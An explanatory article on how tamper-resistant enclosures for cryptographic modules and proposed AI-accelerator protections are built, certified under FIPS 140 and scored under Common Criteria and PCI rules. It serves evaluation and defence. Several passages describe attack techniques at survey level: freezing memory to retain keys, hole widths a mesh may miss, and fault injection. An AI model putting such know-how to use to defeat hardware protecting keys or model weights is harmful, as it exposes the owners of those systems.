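# How security enclosures for cryptographic and AI hardware are tested against physical attack

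## What a security enclosure does and how it is built

A security enclosure is a physical shell around electronics that resists intrusion, reveals it or reacts to it. The best-known examples surround hardware security modules (HSMs), computers that store and use cryptographic keys inside a protected boundary. This boundary separates what the designer protects from what an attacker may be able to reach. Banks use HSMs to handle customers' PINs, and laboratories have certified HSM enclosures against government standards since the 1990s. More recently, several groups have proposed similar enclosures for AI accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the heavy computation of training and running AI models.

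### What the shell protects

Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, traces the HSM back to the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a black box to manage bank PINs. Banks had come to doubt that commercial operating systems would ever keep PINs safe from bank staff, so they moved PIN management into separate hardware. A thief who copies a key can decrypt messages or sign transactions from then on, even if the original stays in the machine. The IBM 4765, an HSM on a plug-in server card, handles PINs, credit-card functions and digital signatures, according to IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)*. It also holds its own key, which it uses to sign messages showing that the card is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

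Attackers who target an AI accelerator usually want the model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, because copying the weights copies the model. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or a cable, but the chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable state attackers, therefore calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and the accelerator's memory. It notes that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. Many of these chips do offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates and encrypts a workload and can prove to outsiders what software is running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that TEEs give some security but were not built for sustained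 attack by a highly capable adversary.

Accelerators may also come to restrict what their owners can do with them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a processor beside each accelerator to check its work against agreed rules, for instance by counting the operations used to train a model. This processor also holds secret keys, and its likely attacker is the owner, who has the hardware in their own building for as long as they like. A bank worries mostly about insiders and visiting repair engineers, who have to get past guards and colleagues.

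### Resisting, revealing and responding

Much of the vocabulary appears in Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), a survey by one of the engineers behind IBM's modules. A tamper-resistant device uses steel or hard resin to slow the attacker down, as a bank vault does, but if the attacker works neatly, the owner may never learn of the loss. A tamper-evident device leaves traces of intrusion that an inspector can find later, such as paint that bleeds a second colour when scratched, or a brittle case that cracks. It does not stop the attacker, and the traces are useless unless someone looks for them. A tamper-responsive device detects the intrusion as it happens and responds, usually by erasing the keys, which engineers call zeroisation.

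Detection need not lead to zeroisation. When someone pulls a 4765 out of its slot, the module sets a warning but keeps its keys. Under the module's security policy (IBM, 2012), the application software determines whether to erase them. If someone makes a hole through the enclosure wall, the module zeroises immediately, without relying on software.

How much of this protection a device needs depends on what its owner or regulator wants to know. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking afterwards what a large stock of accelerators did, as long as nobody could tamper with many of them unnoticed. A guarantee about future use requires more, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break the control open and keep using the accelerator openly. The enclosure therefore has to disable the accelerator permanently before the owner can break the control.

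### The main families of attack

Penetration means making a hole through the wall to reach the circuits. Weingart lists drilling, milling, scraping by hand, lasers, water jets and solvents. These remove material in different ways, so a sensor that catches one may miss another. For example, a sensor can detect a metal cutter because it conducts electricity, but pure water hardly conducts. Removal of the cover means taking off the whole shell, ideally so that it can be put back afterwards.

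Either of these is normally preparation for probing, in which the attacker attaches fine conductors to the circuits to read signals or inject false ones. Imaging by X-ray, tomography or ultrasound helps the attacker plan by showing where the parts lie inside a sealed block and so where the enclosure is weakest.

An attacker can force temperature or voltage out of range without making a hole in the enclosure. Chips behave erratically outside their specified limits, and the circuit that should erase the keys may fail too. The classic attack uses cold, because many modules keep their keys in static RAM, which normally loses its contents when the power goes off. Below about −20 °C it can retain them for several seconds, Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance*, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen for minutes. X-rays or age can also burn the contents into the memory. In one module that had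 run for years on the same master keys, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values at power-up.

Weingart's remedy is to determine the combinations of temperature and voltage at which every circuit works correctly, and to add sensors that stop the module or erase its keys when conditions fall outside that range. Such circuits are called environmental failure protection. Attackers can also listen to a module's radio emissions or measure the current it draws, so designers add metal shielding and power supply filters.

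### The IBM 4765 from the outside in

The failures of older modules help explain the layers of a modern one. In Anderson's account, early HSMs powered the key memory through switches on the lid, so opening the lid destroyed the keys. Attackers could cut through the casing instead. Manufacturers added photocells and tilt switches, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable these on one visit and extract the keys on the next. They then cast the core in epoxy, but a patient person could scrape it away with a knife. So the makers of expensive modules surrounded the core with a barrier that detects damage to itself.

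The 4765 belongs to this last generation. *Certificate #1505*, from the US standards agency NIST, rates it at Level 4, the highest grade of the federal standard FIPS 140-2. The certificate now has "historical" status, which NIST attributes to a change in the rules on random number generators that is unrelated to the enclosure.

The outermost layer is an opaque resin that is hard to penetrate or remove with tools or solvents. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) describe what lies under the resin, partly from taking a specimen apart. They found an envelope made by Gore, a flexible polymer sheet with a printed mesh. A mesh is a dense pattern of conductors whose damage or change signals an intrusion. The sheet wraps around the electronics, so the mesh covers every angle of attack.

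This mesh has four layers of serpentine tracks. On two of the layers, the tracks run diagonally, are about as wide as the spaces between them, and leave small areas uncovered. The other two layers have zigzag tracks that are wider than their spaces, and the tracks of one run exactly along the gaps of the other, so that conductor covers every spot. The layout varies from device to device, which makes it harder to apply what is learned from one specimen to the next. The tracks also show up poorly on X-rays. The sheet is deliberately weak. When Immler and colleagues separated the layers, part of a track stuck to the neighbouring sheet and the track's resistance changed markedly.

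The earlier IBM 4758 has an aluminium shield against radio emissions inside the mesh, so an attacker has to cross the mesh before cutting an opening in the shield. Anderson describes the 4765 as not very different from the 4758.

Inside the envelope, a monitoring circuit continuously measures the resistance of the tracks, and other sensors measure voltage, temperature and stray light. The circuit is active from the moment the module leaves the factory and runs on batteries when the host computer is off. The module keeps its core secrets in a small battery-backed memory, which the circuit erases within microseconds of an alarm, according to IBM. Other memory chips take longer to lose their charge, but the module encrypts the secrets it stores there under keys held in the battery-backed memory, so those secrets become useless once the keys are erased. To prevent burn-in, the battery-backed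 memory regularly inverts its bits so that no cell holds the same value for years.

If the voltage is moderately too high or the temperature is moderately out of range, the module stays in reset until conditions return to normal, and it retains its keys. Extreme values, a very rapid temperature change or penetration of the mesh trigger full zeroisation, which permanently disables the module. Owners of earlier IBM models could revive a card after an alarm, though without its secrets. Removing that option allowed IBM to have the module destroy every secret on the card.

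Most of this description comes from the manufacturer. Immler and colleagues say that little public information exists on such mechanisms, and their dissection confirms how the mesh is built but not how fast the erasure is.

### The smallest hole a mesh is sure to catch

A mesh can miss a hole that falls between its tracks or only nicks one of them. Immler and colleagues therefore ask how wide a hole must be to sever at least one track, wherever it falls.

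If two layers have tracks of width w, and the tracks of one layer cover the gaps of the other, the tracks lie edge to edge when seen from above. The widest hole an attacker can make without severing a track spans two neighbouring tracks and leaves a sliver of each intact. Any hole with a diameter of 2w or more therefore severs a track.

The payment card industry's 2013 test requirements for card terminals, which Immler and colleagues quote, give 6 mil (thousandths of an inch), or about 0.15 mm, for both the width of the tracks and the separation between them. A track and the gap next to it therefore take up about 0.3 mm.

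A pattern with visible gaps does worse. If tracks and spaces both have width w, a hole can be almost 3w wide without severing a track, because it can cover most of one track, the whole space and most of the next track. Tracks 0.1 mm wide are therefore certain to be cut only by holes of at least 0.3 mm, the same guarantee that a gapless pattern gives with tracks 0.15 mm wide. Both rules describe the worst case, and a narrower hole will still cut a track if it lands squarely on one.

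The choice of 0.3 mm makes some practical sense, because the probing needles that Immler and colleagues looked at have shafts about 0.5 mm thick, too thick for a hole that size. The researchers estimate that to expose the surface of a chip, an attacker would need either a single hole of 3 to 6 mm or several small ones, each of which could set off an alarm.

Products vary considerably around this figure. One discontinued housing was claimed to detect 0.5 mm drills. An HP Atalla module has 1 mm tracks and spaces. If its pattern sits on a single layer, the 3w rule would guarantee detection only of drills 3 mm or larger. Even so, one version of that module holds a Level 4 certificate, like the 4765.

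The published figures for the Gore envelope don't quite agree. In their main text, Immler and colleagues put its track width and spacing at around 0.3 mm and infer that detection is certain from about that diameter. In an appendix, they compare it with their own 0.1 mm tracks and describe it as five times coarser, which would make it 0.5 mm. By the 2w rule, either width implies a guaranteed diameter well above 0.3 mm. The two diagonal layers may explain some of the difference, and so may the change in resistance when a track is only partly cut. It is safer to treat 0.3 mm as an industry requirement than as a property of IBM's module, for which nobody seems to have published a measurement.

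### What the battery costs

A module that monitors for tampering at all times needs uninterrupted power. The IBM 4765 treats a flat battery or even a brief drop in voltage as tampering and permanently disables itself, so IBM warns customers not to lay the card on a conductive surface. The owner has to replace the batteries in time, even in a spare card, because they drain in storage too.

Transport is harder still, because a module is exposed to more cold, heat and vibration in a parcel than in a server room. The 4765 permanently disables itself at about −38 °C, give or take three degrees, and at about +90 °C. Anderson notes in *Tamper Resistance* that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and his group has bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. For the older 4764, IBM's *POWER7 information* prescribes a thermally insulated box with gel packs and sets the lower limit for shipping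 at −15 °C.

The 4765 is designed to operate only between 10 and 35 °C, which restricts where it can be used. Leaving this range does not immediately destroy the keys, because the limits for permanent disablement are much further out. The manual for the newer 4769 allows a slightly wider range, 5 to 40 °C (IBM, 2021). As with any alarm, stricter thresholds catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms, meaning tamper responses to something other than an attack. In a module of this kind, a false alarm means the owner loses the whole device.

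Obermaier and Immler (2018) also argue, in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, that a sensitive measurement of the mesh needs more power than a battery-powered circuit can spare.

Some enclosures use a physical unclonable function (PUF), a way to derive a key from random manufacturing variations in a physical object, so that damage to the object destroys the key. In a mesh, the variations are tiny differences in capacitance between tracks. The factory measures them once, derives a key, encrypts the module's secrets with it and then discards the key. At each start, the module measures the mesh again and reconstructs the key, using stored correction data to remove noise. If someone has drilled through the mesh while the power was off, the values no longer match and the secrets stay encrypted, without the need for a battery. Once the module is running, its secrets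 are in ordinary memory, so it still needs an alarm and zeroisation during operation. The measurement must also tolerate heat, cold and wear while still detecting attacks. Chaos Computer Club's *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), the abstract of a talk on such enclosures, lists ageing and sensitivity to the environment among the problems that kept PUFs out of HSMs at the time.

### What a test can measure

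None of these designs can withstand every attack. Immler and colleagues write of certification that some attack will always be possible, and that what matters is how much effort it takes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which discusses accelerators, likewise objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. It sorts attackers into tiers, beginning with companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties.

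A test can check whether an enclosure meets a standard, such as whether its tracks are as narrow as the standard requires. It can measure how well the enclosure detects intrusion, by counting how many holes of a given size set off the alarm. Or it can measure the effort an attack takes, by letting a team try to extract the keys and recording the time, skill and equipment they use. It cannot show that an enclosure is absolutely secure, and a good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the others. The HP and IBM modules have the same grade, although one mesh is several times coarser than the other.

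Failed attacks also provide limited evidence of security. Anderson and his students worked hard on the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, although they did find ways to extract keys through its software interface. This is good evidence that the hardware could resist a skilled university team with the tools of those years. Attackers with modest budgets can now rent equipment that only well-funded organisations once had, and Weingart had already insisted that evaluators repeat their work periodically. Anderson also warns that a module can pass a test of how quickly its memory loses data, then fail it with the same make of memory chip bought a year later.

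## What certification laboratories check

Few buyers can afford to drill into an HSM to test it before buying, so most rely on a certificate. A laboratory checks the module against a published list of requirements, and a module that meets every requirement for a level receives that level. The best-known list for cryptographic hardware is FIPS 140, a standard for US federal agencies that the Canadian government also accepts and private companies may use. FIPS 140-1 appeared in 1994, and FIPS 140-2 replaced it in 2001. The current version is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3.

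### From the standard to the certificate

FIPS 140-3 is only a few pages long because its requirements are now in an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, turns each requirement into tests, specifying what information vendors must provide and what methods laboratories must use. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page, this is meant to make testing objective and consistent across laboratories. ISO sells both standards under single-reader licences, whereas anyone could read the requirements of FIPS 140-2 for free.

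NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the certification scheme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). They can add or change tests, and they issue guidance when a case is unclear. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the CMVP. Officials there review the report, settle any questions with the laboratory and issue the certificate. To keep the laboratories independent, NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-1 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2002) barred them from testing any module they had helped to design, build or document. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), which contains NIST's changes to the ISO tests, requires the laboratory to describe its method and tools and summarise its findings in the report, rather than just answer yes or no.

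The laboratory grades eleven areas, including physical security, user authentication, key management and the module's self-tests. The overall level is the lowest grade in any area, so a module with a Level 4 enclosure and Level 3 authentication is Level 3 overall. Anyone interested in the enclosure has to look up the separate grade for physical security.

The grade also applies only to what lies inside the boundary, which the vendor defines and the laboratory checks against a diagram of the hardware. In 1997 guidance on a module that is a card inside a larger computer, NIST decided that the card needs tamper evidence but the computer's cover does not. Customers might well want seals on the computer too, but the standard would not cover them. A boundary can be much smaller than a card, and several modules on NIST's current certified list are subsystems within a single chip.

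### What each level demands

A multi-chip module contains several connected chips and may be a card, like the IBM 4765, or a standalone box. The levels are cumulative, so a Level 4 module must also meet the requirements of Levels 1 to 3. The table gives the main physical requirements under FIPS 140-3. The *FIPS 140 3 overview* (2019) by atsec, a company that runs testing laboratories, describes the levels similarly.

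| Level | Enclosure of a multi-chip module | Extreme temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, with no tamper protection | No requirement |
| 2 | Opaque coating or enclosure that shows traces of tampering, with seals or locks on covers and doors | No requirement |
| 3 | Hard coating or strong enclosure, with zeroisation when someone opens a cover or door | Protection circuits or a laboratory test |
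| 4 | Envelope that detects penetration and triggers zeroisation, plus protection against fault injection | Protection circuits |

An ordinary, well-made circuit board can pass at Level 1. The laboratory checks that the parts are commercial quality and have the usual protective coatings, but it does not physically attack the board.

One reason to keep tamper evidence at the higher levels is that alarms can have innocent causes. NIST gave the example of a blown power supply that leads a module to erase its keys. If the enclosure looks the same after a fault as after an attack, the owner cannot tell whether to call a repair engineer or start an investigation.

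### Opacity, seals and vents

Level 2 requires opacity because an attacker who can see the components can plan the next step of the attack. In one case in the older guidance, a coating was the same colour as the chips under it, and someone could scratch it enough to read the writing on a chip without leaving an obvious mark. NIST replied that no writing may be visible through an opaque coating, so legible writing is itself a sign of tampering. It suggested that vendors choose a coating that contrasts with the parts underneath.

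Air-cooled modules are harder to judge. At Level 2, ISO/IEC 19790 requires that nobody can make out the components through the vents with an ordinary lamp. At Level 3, the vents must also prevent undetected probing, for example with a bend or baffle behind the opening. NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-2 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003) has a separate entry on fans and slits, which evidently raised questions in practice.

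The guidance for FIPS 140-1, now obsolete, describes the testing of seals and closed enclosures in unusual detail. The tester had to try to remove the enclosure, even if the manufacturer claimed this was impossible, and then close it again without leaving traces. The tester could use only tools and materials from places like hardware stores or hobby shops, which ruled out lasers. The tester also had to practice on some specimens of the product, but fewer than ten.

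The time counted under the guidance included getting through any epoxy or inner shields and waiting for the glue used to reseal the case to dry. It excluded whatever an attacker would then do to the electronics. The module failed if the tester could open it, reach the components and close it again in less than two hours without leaving evidence. Evidence did not have to be visible, so a card that no longer fitted properly into its slot also counted.

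Another rule barred the tester from using any enclosure, label or seal other than the original. This made the test easier to repeat, but real attackers can buy or forge a spare seal. A pass at Level 2 therefore showed that the original seal was hard to lift and put back, but not that an inspector would recognise a good copy.

### Covers, doors and hard coatings

At Level 3, the module has to react when someone opens it. The older guidance allowed testers to remove a cover but not to go through the wall. They could open, pry off or unscrew the cover with a screwdriver, a craft knife or another basic tool. They could not drill, mill, burn, melt, grind or dissolve the enclosure, because NIST reserved those attacks for Level 4. The one exception was for visible rivets and similar fasteners, which testers could drill out before inserting a probe into any opening that appeared.

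The module failed if the tester could disable the alarm before it erased the keys, for instance by lifting the cover slightly and slipping in a probe. NIST reasoned that anyone who can reach the alarm with a probe in time can very likely reach the keys too.

A simple lid switch like those in early HSMs could satisfy this part of the test. At Level 3, the rest of the wall relies on its strength for protection. ISO/IEC 19790 calls for a coating or enclosure so hard to remove or penetrate that the attempt will probably wreck the module.

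The hardness of a Level 3 coating depends largely on the vendor. Under the tests in Schaffer, the vendor describes the hardness or strength of the material and explains why it suits the design. The laboratory then checks that the product matches the description. It must check hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures at which the module will be operated, stored or shipped, since a resin that resists a knife at room temperature may soften in heat or crack in the cold. The text sets no minimum hardness, so two Level 3 coatings may differ considerably.

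### Testing a Level 4 envelope

At Level 4 the tester may attack the wall itself. The enclosure has to detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding, burning, melting or dissolving before the attacker reaches the secrets, and erase them immediately. The alarm has to work whenever the module contains unencrypted keys, even when the host computer is off, which is why many of these modules have batteries.

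In December 1998 NIST explained what counts as a breach of such an envelope, and the explanation remained in the 2002 edition of its guidance. A module fails if the laboratory, with "readily available/obtainable technology", penetrates the barrier and gains undetected physical access to the secrets. If a drill went through the mesh without setting off the alarm but the tester could not get from there to the keys, the module could still pass.

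Under the guidance, laboratories were to assume an attacker who was highly motivated but lacked the technical resources of a major university or government agency. The guidance counted an X-ray machine as readily available, but not an electron tunnelling microscope. What counts as readily available depends on the technology that exists when the laboratory tests the module, so it changes over time, but these changes do not affect certificates already issued. The envelope had to react to anybody, including insiders. The standard did not cover attempts to copy the design rather than extract the keys.

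The guidance on the Level 4 envelope left a lot to the laboratory. It gave no drill sizes, number of attempts or time limit, so two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same envelope if one had a more inventive drilling team. The payment card rules for mesh tracks that Immler and colleagues quote are much narrower in scope, but anyone with a microscope can check a track width and get the same answer. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) suggests what to use in a section on tools for physical testing.

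An alarm is useful only if the erasure it triggers works. Schaffer requires the tester to identify the module's keys, start zeroisation and then try to use each key in a cryptographic operation. Every attempt must fail. The tester also verifies that the erasure finishes before anyone could compromise the keys. Any secret that remains must be encrypted or held inside another certified module.

After a module erases a key, a physical trace may remain in its memory, as happens with frozen or burnt-in memory chips. The standard requires that nobody can retrieve an erased key. Under NIST's text, the tester checks this by reviewing the vendor's documentation and reasoning, with the burden of proof on the vendor. The tester is not required to freeze the memory and read it, so this part of the grade depends on the quality of the vendor's argument and the tester's ability to find flaws in it.

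### Temperature, voltage and induced faults

Certification allows two approaches to temperatures and voltages outside a module's normal range. The module can have environmental failure protection, circuits that continuously monitor temperature and voltage and respond on their own. Or it can undergo environmental failure testing, in which the laboratory heats and cools the module and varies its supply voltage. The module does not need protection circuits to pass this test, as long as it keeps working normally, shuts down or erases its secrets.

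For each condition, a Level 3 vendor can choose either protection circuits or laboratory testing. Level 4 requires protection circuits. The circuits have the advantage of working in every unit for as long as it is in use, while a laboratory test shows only how a few specimens behaved.

Testers start within the normal temperature range and cool the module until it shuts down or erases its secrets, then heat it until it does either. Schaffer also requires the module's public security policy to state the temperature range and how the module responds. Erasing the keys leaves nothing to steal, but a module that shuts down still holds them, so it is safe only if its tamper alarm also works at that temperature. The IBM 4765 uses both responses, depending on how far the temperature deviates from the normal range.

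Level 4 also requires protection against fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage spike or laser pulse. The disturbance can make the chip skip a security check or produce a wrong result from which the attacker can work out the key. Temperature and voltage sensors help against cruder attacks, but a very short disturbance can end before a slow sensor detects it. The vendor has to document its countermeasures. The standard covers attacks that only measure power consumption or radio emissions in a separate area called non-invasive security. NIST describes its requirements as the only major change in FIPS 140-3.

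### The position in December 2026

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, published in February 2025, replaces the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. It rewords and rearranges the requirements, adds some, drops others, and includes a new annex on the secure development and manufacture of modules. The physical security chapter still covers the same topics, including separate clauses on environmental protection and environmental testing. The companion test standard, ISO/IEC 24759, also has a 2025 edition.

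NIST does not seem to have adopted the new edition of either ISO standard. Read literally, a sentence in FIPS 140-3 would have made the new editions take effect automatically, because it applies the latest edition of the standards. But NIST's page on the standards, updated nine months after the new edition came out, still lists the 2012 and 2017 editions. NIST's log of changes to its guidance, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, shows no switch up to 20 November 2026. Laboratories are therefore probably still testing against the older editions.

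The log lists two additions on physical testing. In September 2025 NIST issued guidance on reusing the evidence from physical security tests. Reuse makes sense when a vendor changes only the software, since the laboratory would otherwise have to destroy more specimens of an identical enclosure. However, this means a certificate with a recent date may be based on older physical tests. On 20 November 2026 NIST added guidance on environmental testing, too late to have influenced the tests behind certificates that were active at the start of December. NIST is also trying to automate parts of certification, but its *Test Evidence Workstream* excludes physical tests, so people will continue to do them by hand.

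A bigger change for buyers came on 21 September 2026. NIST's timetable allowed agencies to use modules certified under FIPS 140-2 in new systems until that date. The remaining certificates would then move to the historical list, and NIST says in FIPS 140-3 that nobody should use this list for purchasing decisions. The move is administrative and does not make a Level 4 enclosure any easier to drill. But much of the public evidence about Level 4 hardware, including the work on the IBM 4765 and HP's Atalla, concerns modules certified under the old standard. To return a module to the active list, a vendor has to have it certified again under FIPS 140-3.

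On 4 December 2026, NIST's active list contained 771 certificates. The list gives each module's vendor, name, type and date, but the security levels appear on the individual certificates, so the list does not show how many modules have Level 4 enclosures or who makes them. A large share of the entries are software libraries, which have no enclosure. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator widely used for AI, received certificate 5446 in July 2026, but its listing is not evidence that it resists tampering, because a hardware module can be listed with Level 1 physical security.

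### What a level proves

Modules certified at different levels may have much the same barrier, as HP's Atalla shows. Immler and colleagues looked at two versions of this module, one rated Level 3 and the other Level 4, which apparently differed only in their environmental protection. Under FIPS 140-2, which applied at the time, only Level 4 required either protection circuits or environmental testing, so a module with a complete mesh but neither of these could not be rated above Level 3. Paying more for the Level 4 version would not have bought a finer mesh, and the Level 3 version had a better barrier than its grade required.

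The Atalla and the IBM 4765 are both rated Level 4, but the smallest drill that the mesh is certain to catch is about 3 mm for the Atalla, if its mesh has a single layer, and 0.6 to 1 mm for IBM's envelope, depending on which of the published track widths is right. Both ratings may still be correct, because Level 4 depends on whether the laboratory reached the secrets undetected, and a coarse mesh can pass if the layout behind it leaves nothing useful within reach of the holes it misses. But a buyer cannot tell the two devices apart from the rating alone.

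Vendors still certify related products at different levels. NIST's list has separate entries from the summer of 2026 for a Motorola HSM at Level 2 and at Level 3, with otherwise identical names. The difference could be in the enclosure or in another area, such as authentication, and only the certificates and security policies can show which.

A level means that the tested specimens met a minimum standard, but the margin is unknown. A small number of specimens would be too few to measure it precisely anyway. If a laboratory drills ten holes at random places in an envelope and the alarm goes off every time, the envelope could still miss about a quarter of such holes, because with a 26% miss rate it would detect all ten one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the laboratory would need about 300 holes without a miss. The IBM 4765 permanently disables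 itself after each detected penetration, so the test would require about 300 modules unless the vendor supplied bare covers. Certification does not require testing on this scale. Later production may also differ from the specimens, as in Anderson's example of memory chips that behaved differently a year after the test.

The choice of attacker also limits what certification can show. NIST lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the adversaries that FIPS 140-3 should help against, and the older guidance expressly excluded government agencies. The draft SL5 standard for AI security, however, addresses the most capable state attackers. A Level 4 certificate is relevant evidence for that purpose, because an enclosure that fails against a modestly equipped laboratory will not stop an intelligence service, but passing does not show that an enclosure would stop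 one. NIST warns in FIPS 140-3 that meeting the standard is not enough to make a module secure, and ISO/IEC gives the same warning in the 2025 edition of its standard.

According to NIST, the system is meant to promote the use of certified modules and give agencies a metric for purchasing, so its defenders can reply that it was never supposed to measure strength. The four levels let agencies choose a cost-effective one for their situation, since a module in a guarded facility may not need the enclosure of one that stands unattended. A fixed list of minimum requirements also limits the cost of testing. If laboratories had to keep attacking until they succeeded, the cost would be unpredictable, and the result would depend on which team did the work. With a fixed list, a vendor knows in advance what to build, and a buyer with no expertise in hardware can reject a product whose lid can be removed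 without setting off an alarm.

This is a good defence of Levels 2 and 3, where the older guidance specified the tools, the permitted methods and, for seals, the time. It is weaker for Level 4, where the outcome depends on how well the laboratory searches for a way in. That makes the test somewhat less repeatable, and the buyer still doesn't learn how hard the laboratory tried. Some other certification schemes record this effort by awarding points for the time, skill and equipment an attack needs.

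## Scores for the effort an attack takes

For electronics, the main measure of the effort needed to defeat an enclosure is attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. It comes from Common Criteria, an international standard under which a laboratory tests a product against its vendor's security claims and a certification body, often a government agency, reviews the result.

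Common Criteria covers products as varied as firewalls and smart cards, so enclosures have their own scoring rules. The latest version for the EU's certification scheme is *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. "Security box" is its term for a security enclosure, and the guidance covers devices including HSMs and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. ENISA adapted it from a 2023 document of the same title by SOG-IS, a group of European certification bodies.

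### Finding an attack and repeating it

The guidance divides an attack into two phases, identification and exploitation. Identification means finding the attack and showing that it succeeds, including building any special equipment. It produces a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another specimen, and evaluators assume that a different person does this using the script. Evaluators assign points to each phase and add the two subtotals to get the score.

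| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; up to a day 1/2; up to a week 2/3; up to a month 3/4; longer 5/7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 1/1; expert 2/3; experts in several fields 5/6 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 3/4 |
| Access to samples | Non-functional 1/1; functional 2/2; fully operational 4/4 |
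| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
| Window of opportunity | No risk of detection 0/0; access needed for under an hour 1/1; for under a day 2/3; for a week or more 4/5 |

Evaluators count time in hours of labour, with 8 hours to a day, 40 to a week and 180 to a month. They count only a third of the hours when nobody has to be present, such as while resin hardens or a computer runs. Restricted knowledge means documents that the vendor gives out on request while recording who has them, and sensitive knowledge means the internal design. A non-functional sample lacks its final software but is useful for studying the mechanical construction. A fully operational sample would work in real use, with real keys.

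Standard equipment is available from a shop or online. Specialised equipment is harder to get because of its price or size, and bespoke equipment is made to order, tightly controlled or very expensive. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker must spend with the device while at risk of being caught.

Attackers often need more than one sample, so evaluators multiply the sample points by 1.5 for two samples, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, and 5 for more than ten. They score the whole attack at once, because adding up separate scores for each step would count the same tools and skills several times.

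The successful attack with the lowest total, among those the evaluators find, determines the product's rating. A total below 14 earns no rating. A total of 14 to 15.5 means the product resists attackers with Basic attack potential, 16 to 24.5 means Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 34.5 means Moderate, and 35 or more means High.

### An invented attack

Suppose evaluators find a way to extract a key from an HSM. An expert needs a month to develop the attack, using restricted documents, two functional samples and specialised equipment. A proficient person can then repeat it on an operational module in a week, with the same kind of equipment. Both attackers own the modules they work on, so neither risks being caught.

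| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the device | 2 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotal | 13 | 12 |

The total of 25 is just enough for Moderate. If the second attacker could finish in a day rather than a week, exploitation time would score 2 instead of 3, and the module would fall to Enhanced-Basic with 24 points.

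Other changes raise the score. If the operational module is in a guarded building and the attacker has to work on it there for a week, the window of opportunity adds 5 points, for a total of 30. The same enclosure therefore scores higher against an intruder than against its owner. A sensitive alarm can also raise the score. If it causes the expert to destroy eight samples before getting the method right, the sample points for identification rise from 3 to 8, and the total is again 30. Evaluators have to justify using that many samples, though. According to the guidance, most attacks on payment terminals should need only one or two samples for identification and one for exploitation.

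### Why a hole alone does not count

These points are for a complete attack. Under the ENISA guidance, an attack begins with the preparations and ends when the attacker could gain access to an asset, which is something the device must protect, such as a key. Defeating one security function is not enough. Likewise, under NIST's 1998 explanation of Level 4 envelopes, an undetected hole counts only if it leads to the keys.

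A mesh that is only sure to catch holes of 0.3 mm may well miss a smaller one. A researcher who demonstrates this has learned something about detection, but the effort needed to extract a key is still unknown until someone works out the rest of the attack. A high score may depend as much on the layout and chips behind the mesh as on the mesh itself, so a vendor who puts the same enclosure around different electronics cannot assume that it would earn the same score.

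Evaluators don't have to carry out every step of an attack, as long as it is clear that the complete attack is realistic and leads to an asset. They must allow for any difficulty in turning a laboratory result into a useful attack. They often estimate the exploitation points instead of having a second person repeat the attack, so roughly half of a score may rest on reasoning rather than a test.

### Pass marks for payment devices

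The payment card industry uses attack scores as pass marks. Its standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), approves HSMs that handle PINs and card payments. Version 4.0 of its rules, *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021), sets pass marks that depend on what the attacker achieves.

| Result of the attack | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation |
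|---|---|---|
| Defeating the alarms and reaching internal areas that contain sensitive information | 26 | 13 |
| Modifying or replacing sensitive information or functions | 26 | 13 |
| Penetrating the device and determining a secret or private key | 35 | 15 |

An HSM fails if the laboratory finds an attack that scores below the pass mark. PCI SSC counts entry into a sensitive area even if the attacker has not yet obtained a key, which is stricter than the European rule. A hole that doesn't lead to a sensitive area doesn't count. The key needs nine more points of protection than the area around it, so some of the protection has to come from inside the enclosure. The requirements on extreme temperatures and voltages, and on radio emissions, have no pass mark in points.

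The separate minimum for exploitation prevents a vendor from relying on an attack being hard to discover. An HSM whose lowest-scoring attack received 20 points for identification and 6 for exploitation would total 26 but still fail, because anyone with the attack script could break it easily. PCI SSC has its own points table, so 26 points there may not represent the same effort as 26 on the European scale.

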